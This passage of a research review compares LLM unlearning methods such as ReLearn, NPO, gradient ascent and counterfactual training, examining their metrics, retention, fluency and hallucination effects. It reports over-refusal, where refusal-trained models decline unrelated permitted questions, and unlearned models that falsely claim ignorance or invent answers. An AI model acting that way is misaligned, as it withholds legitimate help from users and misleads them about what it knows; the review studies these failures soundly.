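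The measure of retention is similarly lenient. When asked about an invented author's other awards, Llama originally named two prizes, and its answer gave his portrayal of historical Italian settings as the reason he was nominated. After ReLearn, it named the same prizes, but the reason became a blend of historical and psychological horror. The new answer covers two of the four entities in the original, which is enough to count as retained unless the second model detects the contradiction.

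The linguistic score is meant to detect damaged text. It is the harmonic mean of three quantities, based on perplexity (PPL), Brunet's index (BI) and Honoré's statistic (HS). The last two come from research on the language of people with Alzheimer's disease. Brunet's index is $N^{V^{-0.165}}$ for a text of $N$ words, $V$ of them distinct. It equals 128 for 128 copies of "at", and about 7 for a 25-word sentence with 22 distinct words. Honoré's statistic rises with the share of words that occur only once. Xu and colleagues take logarithms and apply a sigmoid to each measure, but since $\sigma(-\ln x) = 1/(1+x)$, the whole score simplifies to

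$$\mathrm{LS} = \frac{3}{3 + \mathrm{PPL} + \mathrm{BI} + 1/\mathrm{HS}}$$

Honoré's statistic is usually in the hundreds or thousands, so it has almost no effect on the linguistic score. High perplexity can outweigh the other components. On a question about how fans could contact the invented author Priya Gupta, the original model's reply scores 0.16, and the gradient ascent model's reply, which repeats "at", scores 0.02. ReLearn's reply is a well-formed sentence about "established communication channels", but it scores only 0.05 because its perplexity is 47. On TOFU, NPO's replies to retain-set questions had an average perplexity above $10^8$ and a linguistic score near $10^{-8}$, although GPT-4o rated their fluency at 3.80 out of 5. A few replies with enormous perplexity probably account for most of that average perplexity.

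GPT-4o's ratings of fluency and relevance are therefore more useful, but the relevance rating favours ReLearn's style. The instructions to GPT-4o describe a good answer as one that acknowledges the themes of the question without needing to be precise, and ReLearn trains models to reply this way.

A measure of forgetting should at least distinguish a model that has learned the material from one that hasn't. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested twelve measures on 30 models trained on the TOFU material to be forgotten and 30 that were not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, ROUGE scored 0.79 and the truth ratio 0.95. They did not test the knowledge forgetting rate.

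### Results on Llama and Gemma

For Llama, the results without SURE were as follows. Fluency is GPT-4o's rating, from 1 to 5, of replies to forget-set questions.

| Method | KnowUnDo: forgetting, retention, fluency | TOFU: forgetting, retention, fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.02, 0.98, 4.90 | 0.03, 0.94, 4.88 |
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 1.00, 0.06, 1.01 | 1.00, 0.22, 1.03 |
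| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 1.00, 0.13, 1.20 | 1.00, 0.00, 1.03 |
| NPO, retain loss | 0.99, 0.45, 1.12 | 1.00, 0.54, 1.25 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 0.82, 0.35, 4.65 | 0.68, 0.35, 3.76 |
| ReLearn | 0.88, 0.74, 4.94 | 0.81, 0.98, 4.76 |

ReLearn removed less of the target knowledge than most of the baselines but preserved far more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep. Adding SURE rarely helped. When applied to NPO with the retain loss, it raised retention slightly on TOFU, to 0.58, but reduced it to 0.26 on KnowUnDo.

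ReLearn's retain loss trains directly on the kind of answers TOFU tests, which makes its retention of 0.98 there less impressive. On KnowUnDo's new questions, retention fell from 0.98 to 0.74, so the model also lost a good deal of the knowledge it was meant to keep.

On KnowUnDo, NPO with the KL penalty removed almost as much knowledge as ReLearn and still produced fluent replies, so lowering the probability of an answer does not always damage a model's language. Its main weakness was poor retention of other facts. Damaged language and lost facts can also occur separately under the ordinary retain loss. When asked about the parents of Sanna Kaarina Laaksonen, a TOFU author whose details should have been retained, an NPO model produced blank lines and then a readable sentence. It correctly gave one profession as financial advisor but changed the other from investigative journalist to interior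 designer. ReLearn reproduced the original answer.

The gap in retention was smaller on Gemma. On KnowUnDo, ReLearn scored 0.86 on forgetting and 0.66 on retention, while NPO with the retain loss scored 0.94 and 0.59. The gap in fluency remained large on forget-set questions, where ReLearn scored 4.87 and NPO 1.85. On retain-set questions, NPO's fluency was 4.88, almost equal to ReLearn's 4.99.

Three volunteers also rated replies without knowing which model had produced them:

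| Method | Forgetting | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 4.94 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| NPO | 4.82 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| ReLearn | 4.30 | 4.72 | 4.90 |

The volunteers' ratings agree closely with GPT-4o's, which makes GPT-4o's fluency ratings more credible. But both baselines used the ordinary retain loss with SURE, so the volunteers did not see the fluent NPO version with the KL penalty.

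The same models hardly differed on general tests. Llama's MMLU score was 45.2 per cent before unlearning, 44.2 after gradient ascent, 44.3 after NPO and 44.9 after ReLearn. On GSM8K, the scores were 19.0, 18.6, 18.0 and 19.6 per cent, in the same order. The gradient ascent model still solved about as many school mathematics problems as before, even though it replied to questions about invented authors with repeated words. In this experiment, the damage was mostly confined to questions that resembled the forget set.

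### Unequal retain training

ReLearn's advantage over the fluent version of NPO is mostly in retention, but ReLearn also had more retention training. It used two retain terms (the ordinary retain loss and a KL penalty) plus generic data, whereas each baseline used only one of the retain terms. Xu and colleagues did not report NPO with all three, or ReLearn with only one retain term, so their comparison can't separate the effect of replacement answers from that of the extra retention training.

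The only related test suggests that the protection matters. On KnowUnDo, ReLearn's ROUGE-L score on retained questions was 0.20 higher than NPO's with the retain loss. Halving the generic data reduced that lead by about a third.

Xu and colleagues also applied ReLearn to a model that NPO had already damaged. Retention and language quality improved considerably, but retention stayed lower than when ReLearn was used from the start. They take this as evidence that reverse optimisation damages stored knowledge. That may well be true, but the improvement could have come from training on the retain set rather than on the vague answers.

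*Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on the retain terms. Its method, D2F, breaks each forget-set answer into separate facts and removes the smallest set of facts that would reveal the private information. The model then writes a new answer from the remaining facts, and training uses the new and old answers as a preference pair. D2F also includes an ordinary retain loss and a KL penalty. The researchers removed each component in turn and tested the result on the TOFU task of forgetting 10 per cent of the authors.

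Without the KL penalty, the fluency of D2F's replies to forget-set questions fell from 4.93 to 2.23, and their relevance from 4.20 to 2.07. Removing the ordinary retain loss lowered fluency only to 4.50. So a method with well-formed replacement answers can still produce poor text when it lacks a KL penalty. Because a retain term can affect fluency on forget-set questions, the unequal retain terms in the ReLearn comparison could have affected fluency as well as retention. The result doesn't show that ReLearn would fail in the same way, since D2F also lowers the probability of the old answer.

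### Another group's test of ReLearn

Cong and colleagues also compared ReLearn with gradient ascent, NPO and DPO, using the same forgetting and retention rates. ReLearn again retained more than the two reverse methods:

| Method | TOFU: forgetting, retention | KnowUnDo: forgetting, retention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.00, 0.20 | 1.00, 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.95, 0.50 | 0.95, 0.38 |
| DPO | 0.85, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.66 |
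| ReLearn | 0.92, 0.82 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| D2F | 0.89, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.88 |

This is only partly an independent replication, because many of the other figures for gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU are identical to those Xu and colleagues published. The perplexities and linguistic scores for DPO on TOFU also match those for ReLearn on KnowUnDo in all four places, which looks like a copying error.

The results for ReLearn on TOFU are less favourable than those in the original paper. Its ROUGE-L score on retained questions was 0.47, compared with 0.98 originally, and GPT-4o's relevance rating was 3.07 instead of 4.72. This suggests that the vague style had spread to answers about authors whom the model should have remembered. Qiu and colleagues group training on substitute responses with gradient ascent and NPO as simple methods that often harm general ability, because much of the training text is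 unrelated to the knowledge to be removed. But ReLearn was a baseline in this comparison, and researchers testing their own method may not have found the best settings for a rival.

Cong and colleagues also collected new human ratings, which are more informative than the repeated figures. Three volunteers scored replies to 100 TOFU questions from 1 to 3. ReLearn scored 2.67 for forgetting and 2.07 for retention, NPO 2.86 and 1.50, and DPO 2.10 and 2.20. The volunteers agreed that ReLearn preserved more than NPO, but they rated its replies to retained questions as less relevant than DPO's (1.97 compared with 2.45). D2F had the best retention score (2.76) and slightly less forgetting than ReLearn (2.56).

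### Comparing tuned methods

The baselines may also have done badly because their training went too far. On TOFU, gradient ascent and NPO with the retain loss reduced ROUGE-L on forget-set questions to 0.00 and 0.01. ReLearn scored 0.29, much closer to the 0.36 of a model never trained on those questions.

Xu and colleagues tuned the baselines' learning rates, which set the size of each update, and reported the results with the best balance of forgetting, retention and linguistic score. They tried four values but none between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, so they could have missed a better setting in that range. They do not describe tuning the weight of the retain term or NPO's $\beta$. On TOFU, they chose a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for NPO with the retain loss, 30 times ReLearn's, and NPO made five passes through its data compared with ReLearn's two.

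The learning rate may explain much of the variation in NPO's fluency. With the KL penalty, fluency on forget-set questions was 4.65 at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ (Llama on KnowUnDo), 3.76 at $10^{-4}$ (Llama on TOFU) and 2.03 at $3 \times 10^{-4}$ (Gemma on KnowUnDo). The models and data also differ, so this is only suggestive. Xu and colleagues plotted forgetting and retention for a series of saved models on KnowUnDo and found that none of the baselines combined the two as well as ReLearn did, which suggests that stopping the baselines earlier would not have been enough.

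Dorna and colleagues tuned their methods more thoroughly, with 27 trials for each. They used Llama-3.2-1B and the TOFU task of forgetting 10 per cent of the authors. They did not include ReLearn, but they tested three other methods that use replacement answers: AltPO, DPO with refusals, and refusal training by ordinary cross-entropy. Two of them, Vineeth Dorna and Anmol Mekala, had also helped develop AltPO, so they had little reason to make it look worse than it was.

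The final score is the harmonic mean of three scores between 0 and 1, for forgetting, privacy and utility. The forgetting score is higher when less of the knowledge remains. The privacy score measures how closely the model resembles a retrained one when an outsider tries to detect whether the forget set was in its training data. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with a classifier's score for whether replies to forget-set questions are gibberish.

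| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Refusals, cross-entropy | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

Replacement answers had no overall advantage over NPO here, and SimNPO, a reverse method, did best. But the overall ranking depends heavily on privacy, and the researchers chose each method's settings using only forgetting and utility. This favours settings that take forgetting beyond the level of a retrained model, which lowers the privacy score. Without privacy, AltPO beats NPO, but gradient difference beats both. The harmonic means of the other two scores are 0.87 for gradient difference, 0.76 for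 AltPO, 0.71 for DPO with refusals, 0.68 for NPO and 0.49 for SimNPO.

The utility scores bear more directly on collapse. Utility is the harmonic mean of two numbers, neither of which can exceed 1, so NPO's score of 0.99 means that its fluency was at least about 97 per cent of the original model's. The same calculation gives at least 65 per cent for gradient difference, which is gradient ascent with the ordinary retain loss. In the ReLearn comparison, gradient difference had a fluency of 1.03 out of 5 on TOFU. The two comparisons used different models and measures of fluency, but the utility scores are hard to reconcile with the view that reverse optimisation inevitably ruins a model's language.

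NPO scored high, but in the AltPO experiments far fewer of its replies than of AltPO's were sensible answers to the question. A gibberish detector can pass a grammatical sentence that doesn't answer the question, so replacement answers may still make replies more relevant even where tuning has removed most of the difference in fluency.

Refusal training by cross-entropy, the closest of these methods to ReLearn, scored only 0.08 for forgetting. Cong and colleagues found a similar but smaller weakness when they replaced the private parts of each TOFU answer with the word "REDACTED" in brackets. Ordinary training on the redacted answers gave a forgetting rate of 0.63 and a retention rate of 0.90. Using the same answers in preference pairs, with the original as the rejected answer, raised forgetting to 0.81 and lowered retention to 0.86.

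ReLearn reached forgetting rates of 0.81 to 0.92 on TOFU without any such push, perhaps because it trains on many variants of each question. But the two groups also used different measures. ReLearn's forgetting rate depends on what the model writes in reply to a question. Of the four measures behind the 0.08, two give the model the beginning of the true answer and check whether it can continue, and the other two compare the probabilities of prepared answers. A model trained on replacement answers may still be able to complete the original answer, so ReLearn could do much worse on those measures than on its own.

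## Experiments that find replacement answers more damaging

Ye and colleagues' results were almost the opposite of those from the ReLearn experiments. They tested seven methods on RWKU, the benchmark about real, famous people. The three methods that trained the model on false answers damaged its other knowledge the most, relative to how much they made it forget. To find out why, the researchers added new measures to the benchmark and named the extended version RWKU+.

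The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and trained LoRA matrices in the attention layers. Three of the seven methods used false answers. Counterfactual tuning, the simplest of these, trains the model with the ordinary loss on invented passages about a person. DPO-CF asks for a description of the person and uses preference pairs that favour an invented passage over the model's original reply. AltPO uses invented answers to specific questions. The other four methods were gradient ascent, NPO, ordinary refusal training and DPO with refusals. The RWKU benchmark has retain questions for testing but supplies no retain text for training, and none of the paper's training objectives includes a retain term.

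### Retain Cost

Retain Cost is the accuracy a model loses on the retain questions, divided by the accuracy it loses on the forget questions:

$$C_r = \frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f}$$

The retain set consists of RWKU's questions on neighbouring knowledge. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a model from which knowledge of Stephen King has been removed should be unable to name the author of *The Shining*, but should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film. On Llama, gradient ascent lowered accuracy from 0.923 to 0.468 on the forget set and from 0.921 to 0.793 on the retain set. Its Retain Cost is therefore 0.128 divided by 0.455, or 0.28.

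| Method | Llama: forget, retain, cost | Mistral: forget, retain, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.923, 0.921, none | 0.799, 0.825, none |
| Gradient ascent | 0.468, 0.793, 0.28 | 0.263, 0.584, 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.351, 0.731, 0.33 | 0.454, 0.650, 0.51 |
| Refusal training | 0.517, 0.741, 0.44 | 0.298, 0.574, 0.50 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.452, 0.689, 0.54 | 0.556, 0.684, 0.58 |
| AltPO | 0.281, 0.528, 0.61 | 0.281, 0.455, 0.71 |
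| DPO-CF | 0.368, 0.410, 0.92 | 0.300, 0.371, 0.91 |
| Counterfactual tuning | 0.624, 0.532, 1.30 | 0.651, 0.590, 1.60 |

(The accuracies for DPO with refusals on Llama actually give a cost of 0.49, so one of the published figures is probably wrong.)

The ratio of damage to forgetting can be high because a method does a lot of damage or because it causes very little forgetting. On Llama, counterfactual tuning and AltPO did almost the same damage, with losses of 0.389 and 0.394 on the retain set, but counterfactual tuning has twice the ratio because it achieved less than half the forgetting. The ratio also spreads damage evenly over every unit of forgetting, although gradient ascent tends to do most of its damage late in training.

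Comparing methods that caused similar amounts of forgetting avoids both problems. On Mistral, gradient ascent, refusal training, AltPO and DPO-CF all lowered forget accuracy by 0.50 to 0.54. Retain accuracy fell by 0.24 with gradient ascent, 0.25 with refusal training, 0.37 with AltPO and 0.45 with DPO-CF. The two methods that train on false answers, AltPO and DPO-CF, therefore did between one and a half times and twice as much damage as gradient ascent. Ye and colleagues emphasise a more than fourfold difference for Llama, but this much smaller gap is better evidence.

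The original RWKU experiments compare the two methods at even more closely matched levels of forgetting. When Jin and colleagues trained all of Llama's weights, gradient ascent and DPO with invented descriptions each reduced the forget score from 79.6 to 41.9. The score on neighbouring knowledge fell from 90.7 to 79.0 under gradient ascent and to 55.2 under DPO. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, gradient ascent lowered the score only from 53.5 to 52.5, while DPO lowered it to 25.8. DPO with LoRA avoided this drop on TriviaQA but reduced the forget score only to 69.5.

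These figures correspond to Retain Costs of 0.31 for gradient ascent and 0.94 for DPO, close to the values in RWKU+. The result is therefore repeatable, but it hasn't been independently confirmed, because Ye and colleagues built on the same data and code.

### Over-refusal

Refusal training reduced retain accuracy more than gradient ascent did on both models. Ye and colleagues found that the loss was mainly on direct questions. They attribute this to over-refusal, in which a model trained to decline questions about one person also declines unrelated questions.

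In the original RWKU scores, the damage depends heavily on the form of the question. After refusal training of all the weights, Llama's score on neighbouring questions fell from 85.3 to 45.6, but its score on neighbouring sentences with a blank to fill in fell only from 95.6 to 86.9. On the forget set, its score fell from 76.4 to 13.4 on questions and from 85.9 to 72.7 on blanks. The model had mostly learned to decline questions, no matter who they were about.

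Refusal can spread even further. In the CiPO experiments, Li and colleagues also tested a reasoning model based on Qwen3-8B. Refusal training with ReasonedIDK reduced its accuracy from 82 per cent to below 1 per cent on the forget set, and from 78 per cent to zero on the retain set.

Ye and colleagues argue that over-refusal is still easier to manage than making up answers, because further training on unrelated questions can partly correct it, whereas making models even slightly more truthful takes developers a great deal of effort. They did not test how much work either fix would take.

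### Replacement answers that contradict each other

The first cause Ye and colleagues propose is contradiction among the false answers, which they call knowledge conflict. If a language model writes each invented passage separately, one may say that Stephen King was born in Beijing and another that he was born in London. Contradictions can also be indirect. Changing King's father in one passage and his grandfather in another may produce an impossible family tree.

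They looked for this effect in the gradients. For two training passages $x$ and $x'$, with gradients $g$ and $g'$, they calculated the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(g, g') = \frac{g \cdot g'}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g'\rVert}$$

A positive value means a small training step on one passage also lowers the loss on the other, while a negative value means the step raises it.

The formula for the logits shows when contradictory passages start to interfere. Suppose that after "Stephen King was born in", a model gives the true answer, Portland, a probability of 0.90, gives Beijing and London 0.01 each, and spreads the rest thinly over many tokens. The gradient for a Beijing passage is the vector of probabilities with 1 subtracted at Beijing, and the gradient for a London passage has 1 subtracted at London instead. The cosine similarity between these gradients is about 0.44, because training on either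 passage lowers Portland's probability. Once Beijing and London have a probability of 0.5 each, the similarity is $-1$.

The contradictory passages therefore all train the model away from the true answer, but toward different replacements. Averaged over all the passages, the two pushes cancel when the model gives each replacement a probability of 0.5. However, training uses small batches, so a batch with more Beijing passages moves the weights one way and a later batch moves them back. Ye and colleagues suspect that this unnecessary movement damages other knowledge.

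For each person, they compared true passages with an equal number of independently invented ones. Fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs of true passages had negative similarity, compared with nearly half of the invented pairs. They measured similarity after 100 warm-up steps, because without them the values clustered around zero for every kind of text. Their notation indicates that the warm-up text was counterfactual. If so, all the true passages would have pushed the model back towards the same facts, which could have made them look more consistent than in ordinary training.

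Their remedy starts from a single profile of each person that lists facts such as birth date, birthplace, education and family. A language model replaces these facts together so that they agree, for example by pairing Beijing as the birthplace with China as the country. It then writes 500 varied passages from the new profile. A pattern-matching program checks each passage against the profile and sends back any that fail. This catches a wrong birthplace, but it can easily miss a contradiction in details that the profile doesn't cover.

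The average similarity between passages rose to 0.694, with almost no negative pairs. Because both sets of passages are false, this comparison is less vulnerable to the warm-up problem.

The researchers then mixed consistent and independently written passages in different proportions and trained Llama on each mixture. The last column below is calculated from their results:

| Share of consistent passages | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Retain Cost |
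|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.80 |
| 25 per cent | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.81 |
| 50 per cent | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.82 |
| 75 per cent | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.77 |
| 90 per cent | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.69 |
| 100 per cent | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.65 |

The calculation uses Llama's original accuracies from the main comparison, 0.923 and 0.921, because the mixing experiment has no starting scores. These accuracies should apply because the model and benchmark are the same, and a small error in them would matter little. If both were 0.05 lower, the first and last calculated values would be 0.78 and 0.61.

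Removing every contradiction lowered Retain Cost from 0.80 to 0.65. Gradient ascent's Retain Cost was 0.28, so contradictions account for about 30 per cent of the gap. This estimate is rough because the 0.80 run, whose mixture had no consistent passages, should be equivalent to the counterfactual tuning in the main comparison, which had a Retain Cost of 1.30. This 0.50 difference is over three times the reduction from removing contradictions. Comparing 0.65 with 1.30 would attribute nearly two-thirds of the gap to contradictions, but that share would include the effect of whatever else differed between the runs.

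Ye and colleagues conclude that even a few contradictory passages spoil the result, because forget accuracy stayed near 0.5 until the last one was gone. Retain Cost fell more gradually, and most of its improvement came by 90 per cent. The sudden drop in forget accuracy is also hard to explain, because if nine passages in ten agree on Beijing, the model should already give it most of the probability. The experiments used a single random seed, so some of the jump may be chance.

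AltPO's results are another reason to doubt that contradiction is the main cause. AltPO deliberately trains on several incompatible answers to each question, yet it had the lowest Retain Cost of the three false-answer methods on both models. Consistent passages didn't protect general knowledge either. Llama scored 0.475 on TriviaQA with independently written passages and 0.441 with consistent ones.

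Consistency also adds work. Training took about 8 minutes per person for gradient ascent and 10 for counterfactual tuning. For the consistent version, the model being unlearned first had to write hundreds of passages, and a program had to check each against the profile.

### Invented answers to unrelated questions

The other proposed cause is that training on falsehoods teaches a general habit of making things up, which Ye and colleagues call hallucination spillover. They measured it with HaluEval, a collection of ordinary user queries with replies from ChatGPT, some of them containing inventions that human annotators have labelled. If $\Delta_R$ is the fall in the non-hallucination rate, Hallucination Cost is

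$$C_h = \frac{\Delta_R}{\Delta_f}$$

The non-hallucination rates, with Hallucination Cost in brackets, were as follows:

| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.708 | 0.819 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.657 (0.11) | 0.772 (0.09) |
| NPO | 0.662 (0.08) | 0.795 (0.07) |
| Refusal training | 0.851 (−0.35) | 0.764 (0.11) |
| DPO with refusals | 0.918 (−0.44) | 0.715 (0.43) |
| AltPO | 0.454 (0.40) | 0.566 (0.49) |
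| DPO-CF | 0.449 (0.50) | 0.335 (0.97) |
| Counterfactual tuning | 0.382 (1.24) | 0.706 (0.77) |

On Llama, all three false-answer methods lowered the rate by at least 0.25, compared with about 0.05 for gradient ascent and NPO. (The published cost of 1.24 for counterfactual tuning is slightly too high. Its fall of 0.326 and its forgetting of 0.299 give 1.09.)

Llama appears more truthful after refusal training. Ye and colleagues attribute this to over-refusal, which HaluEval's scoring rewards because a model that declines to answer cannot state a falsehood. Refusals brought no such benefit on Mistral, where DPO with refusals lowered the rate by 0.104, almost as much as counterfactual tuning did. A model can therefore get worse on this test without training on false answers.

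It is also unclear what the test measures. The human labels apply to ChatGPT's replies, and Ye and colleagues do not explain how they derived a rate for the unlearned models. If the models had to judge whether ChatGPT's replies contained invented information, the score reflects how well they recognise falsehoods, not how often they produce them. The formal definition of spillover has a similar weakness, because it counts any increase in replies that differ from the correct answer, even when the cause is refusal or ordinary forgetting.

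The earlier RWKU results support the claim in part. Jin and colleagues had already suggested that DPO with invented descriptions rewards fabrication. When they trained all of Llama's weights this way, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 36.8 to 31.5, compared with 35.9 after gradient ascent. In the mixing experiment, however, TruthfulQA scores hardly varied with the proportion of consistent passages. The model trained only on consistent passages has no HaluEval score, so it is still unclear whether one coherent set of falsehoods spreads less than many contradictory ones.

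### Honesty about what the model has forgotten

Some researchers would object to false answers even if they never spread beyond the forget set. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) call unlearning honest if the model then admits that it doesn't know the forgotten fact, keeps admitting this when asked again, and stays useful and honest about everything else. A model that invents a substitute for the fact is dishonest under this definition, so counterfactual training fails it regardless of experimental results. They argue that a plausible falsehood misleads users more than an admission of ignorance does.

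A retrained model wouldn't necessarily meet this standard, since it would often make up a plausible answer instead of admitting ignorance.

Gu and colleagues tested nine existing methods on the biology part of WMDP, mainly with the Zephyr model. None met their definition. Refusal training failed because the refusals were shallow. After this training, Llama-3-8B declined only 15 per cent of the questions, and it maintained only about a third of those refusals when asked whether it was really sure it didn't know. Its multiple-choice accuracy was 70.7 per cent, compared with 71.1 before unlearning. Many of its claims of ignorance were therefore probably false.

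The gradient ascent methods failed differently. On a set of general knowledge questions, the original Zephyr answered 1,591 correctly, and the NPO version answered 53. Some of these models appeared very honest when Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option on the WMDP questions, but the NPO models were choosing a position in the list rather than admitting ignorance. On Llama, the NPO model chose the fifth option 71 per cent of the time, and it did so equally often when the researchers replaced the text with "I like the weather in California". When they shuffled the order of the options for Zephyr, its NPO version chose "I don't know" about 19 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected by chance.

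Methods that scramble a model's internal representations did best at making it forget while keeping its other abilities, but the resulting models seldom answered that they didn't know. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks, one such model gave a made-up description of the drug. So a model can give confident made-up answers even when the forgetting method doesn't train it on any.

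To correct this, Gu and colleagues further train a model whose representations have already been scrambled. Their method, ReVa, moves the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards the pattern that appears when it declines unanswerable questions. The model then refused 61 per cent of the forget-set questions, and 45 per cent both when first asked and when asked again. Ordinary refusal training after the same scrambling gave corresponding rates of 63 and 26 per cent. In a longer test, ReVa's refusal rate still fell from 64 to 25 per cent over five rounds.

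The follow-up question favours agreeable models, since answering "yes" to "Are you really sure you don't know?" counts as keeping to the refusal. The study also includes no model trained on counterfactual or vague answers, so it doesn't measure ReLearn's honesty. ReLearn's vague replies avoid specific falsehoods but don't admit ignorance.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Retain Cost makes it possible to put the opposing experiments side by side. For ReLearn, the fall in the knowledge retention rate can stand in for lost retain accuracy, and the rise in the knowledge forgetting rate for lost forget accuracy. The measures differ between experiments, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

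| Experiment | Gradient ascent | NPO | Replacement answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU+, Llama | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.61 to 1.30 (false) |
| RWKU+, Mistral | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.71 to 1.60 (false) |
| CiPO, real people | 0.82 | 1.31 | −0.05 (false) |
| ReLearn, KnowUnDo | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.28 (vague) |

The CiPO row uses a reasoning model based on Llama, and the ReLearn row uses the versions of gradient ascent and NPO with the ordinary retain loss. A negative drop in retain accuracy means that accuracy rose.

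Much of the disagreement comes from how far each group ran gradient ascent. Xu and colleagues continued until the model had forgotten everything by their measure and could produce only gibberish. In RWKU+, gradient ascent left Llama with about half its accuracy on the forget set. The RWKU experiments also removed one person at a time. In the original RWKU experiments, doing so with gradient ascent left the variety of the model's wording almost unchanged (an entropy-based score fell from 705.8 to 705.1). When Jin and colleagues tried to remove 30 people at once, gradient ascent began to collapse. Gradient ascent is therefore a strong competitor when the task is small and training stops early, but a weak one when the task is large and training continues until forgetting is complete.

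Retain training also affects how much damage replacement answers do. ReLearn and CiPO both train on a retain set, but RWKU+ used no retain training for its false-answer methods. When Mekala and colleagues trained models on invented alternatives in TOFU with a retain loss, the models kept nearly all their utility.

But retain training can't be the whole explanation. In the CiPO experiments, gradient ascent with a retain loss reduced retain accuracy from 79 to 45 per cent, while CiPO raised it to 81 per cent. The source of the false answers doesn't explain the difference either, because the model being unlearned generated them in both CiPO and the Llama experiments of RWKU+. However, CiPO tested retention on the same questions that its retain loss trained on, which made its test easier than RWKU's questions about neighbouring facts.

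ReLearn's replacement answers are also vaguer. Two vague replies about how to contact somebody are unlikely to contradict each other, and neither trains the model to state a specific falsehood. If the two causes proposed by Ye and colleagues are right, ReLearn should suffer less from both. But vagueness can spread to answers about other topics. In Cong and colleagues' test, models trained with ReLearn gave less relevant answers about retained authors. Nobody has yet compared vague answers, false answers and refusals under the same retain training.

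The form of the training text probably explains part of the difference among the false-answer methods. Counterfactual tuning uses whole passages, and most of the words in an invented biography are unrelated to the fact being tested. The model can learn to continue such a biography without learning to answer the question differently, which would explain why it forgot so little under counterfactual tuning. AltPO and ReLearn both train on questions and answers, the format that most of the tests use. AltPO also trains the model to make the old answer less likely, so the format alone can't explain why it does less damage.

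Finally, the two groups looked for different kinds of damage. Xu and colleagues measured fluency and relevance, which reveal gibberish but not convincing false answers. Their forgetting rate counts a contradiction of the true answer as a success, and neither of their general tests, MMLU and GSM8K, requires a model to recall facts about people in its own words. Ye and colleagues measured hallucination and knowledge of neighbouring facts, where false answers are most likely to do harm, but not whether the replies were readable. A model that replies "at at at" would therefore score badly on Xu and colleagues' measures. A model that says Stephen King was born in Beijing would score badly on Ye and colleagues' measures only if it also started giving false answers to other questions.

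## The cognitive-conflict explanation and its evidence

Xu and colleagues offer their own explanation for the broken text that gradient ascent and NPO can produce. They write that the disrupted probabilities "resemble cognitive conflict", a clash between what a model has stored and what its inputs or training objective require. They also make a stronger, causal claim. Reverse optimisation, they argue, makes word choice more random, which creates a mismatch between the model before and after unlearning. In their account, this mismatch limits how well the model can understand questions and write coherent replies.

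Their wording can be read in two ways. In the first reading, the harm comes from training a model against something it knows. This conflict should be greatest at the start, while the model still holds the fact, and should fade as the model forgets. But gradient ascent pushes least at the start, and in the run that Wang and colleagues measured, most of the harm came later. In the second reading, the conflict is the gap between the old model and the new one. This gap does grow during training, but then a larger conflict only means that training has moved the model further, so the explanation adds nothing to the one based on drift.

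Unlearning researchers also use "conflict" to mean contradictions among false answers, which Ye and colleagues studied, and opposition between forget-set and retain-set gradients. Researchers can measure both with dot products or cosine similarities. Xu and colleagues don't propose a way to measure the clash between stored knowledge and a training objective, so they can't show that a larger clash does more damage.

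### Where the comparison comes from

The paper they cite for cognitive conflict, *The Earth is Flat because…* (2023), is about conversation, not training. Xu, Lin and colleagues, led by a different Xu, tried to talk models out of correct answers. For example, when a model answered that Jonah was the person in the Bible swallowed by a whale, the researchers insisted for up to four turns that it was Noah. They either repeated the claim or used logical, emotional or credibility-based arguments that GPT-4 had written. After each turn, they asked the question again in multiple-choice form and left this check out of the chat history.

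By the end of the conversations, GPT-4 had switched to a wrong answer on 20.7 per cent of the questions it had first answered correctly, and Llama-2-7B-chat on 78.2 per cent. The conversations did not change the models' weights. The test also couldn't detect gibberish, because the researchers resampled whenever a reply matched none of the options. *The Earth is Flat because…* therefore shows that contradiction can make a model choose a different answer, which is closer to the goal of counterfactual training than to collapse.

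Xu and colleagues also compare the repetitive text to the speech of people with Alzheimer's disease, and the behaviour of the damaged model's later layers to the memory loss in that disease. They compare ReLearn to the way people update memories. Neither comparison provides a mechanism. Alzheimer's disease destroys brain cells, so if the Alzheimer's comparison suggests any cause, it is damage rather than a clash between beliefs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that how training restructures knowledge needs more theoretical work.

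### The probability seesaw

Their evidence from inside the models comes from three analyses. In all three, the gradient ascent and NPO models had been trained with the ordinary retain loss and SURE's selective updates.

For the first analysis, Xu and colleagues plotted each model's five most likely next tokens on KnowUnDo. The original Llama spread its probability over several tokens. In the NPO model, the original's second most likely token had become the most likely. In the gradient ascent model, the probability had moved to apparently random tokens. They describe these results as successive steps of a probability seesaw effect, in which training lowers the probability of the top answer, a likely alternative rises, and training then lowers that alternative too.

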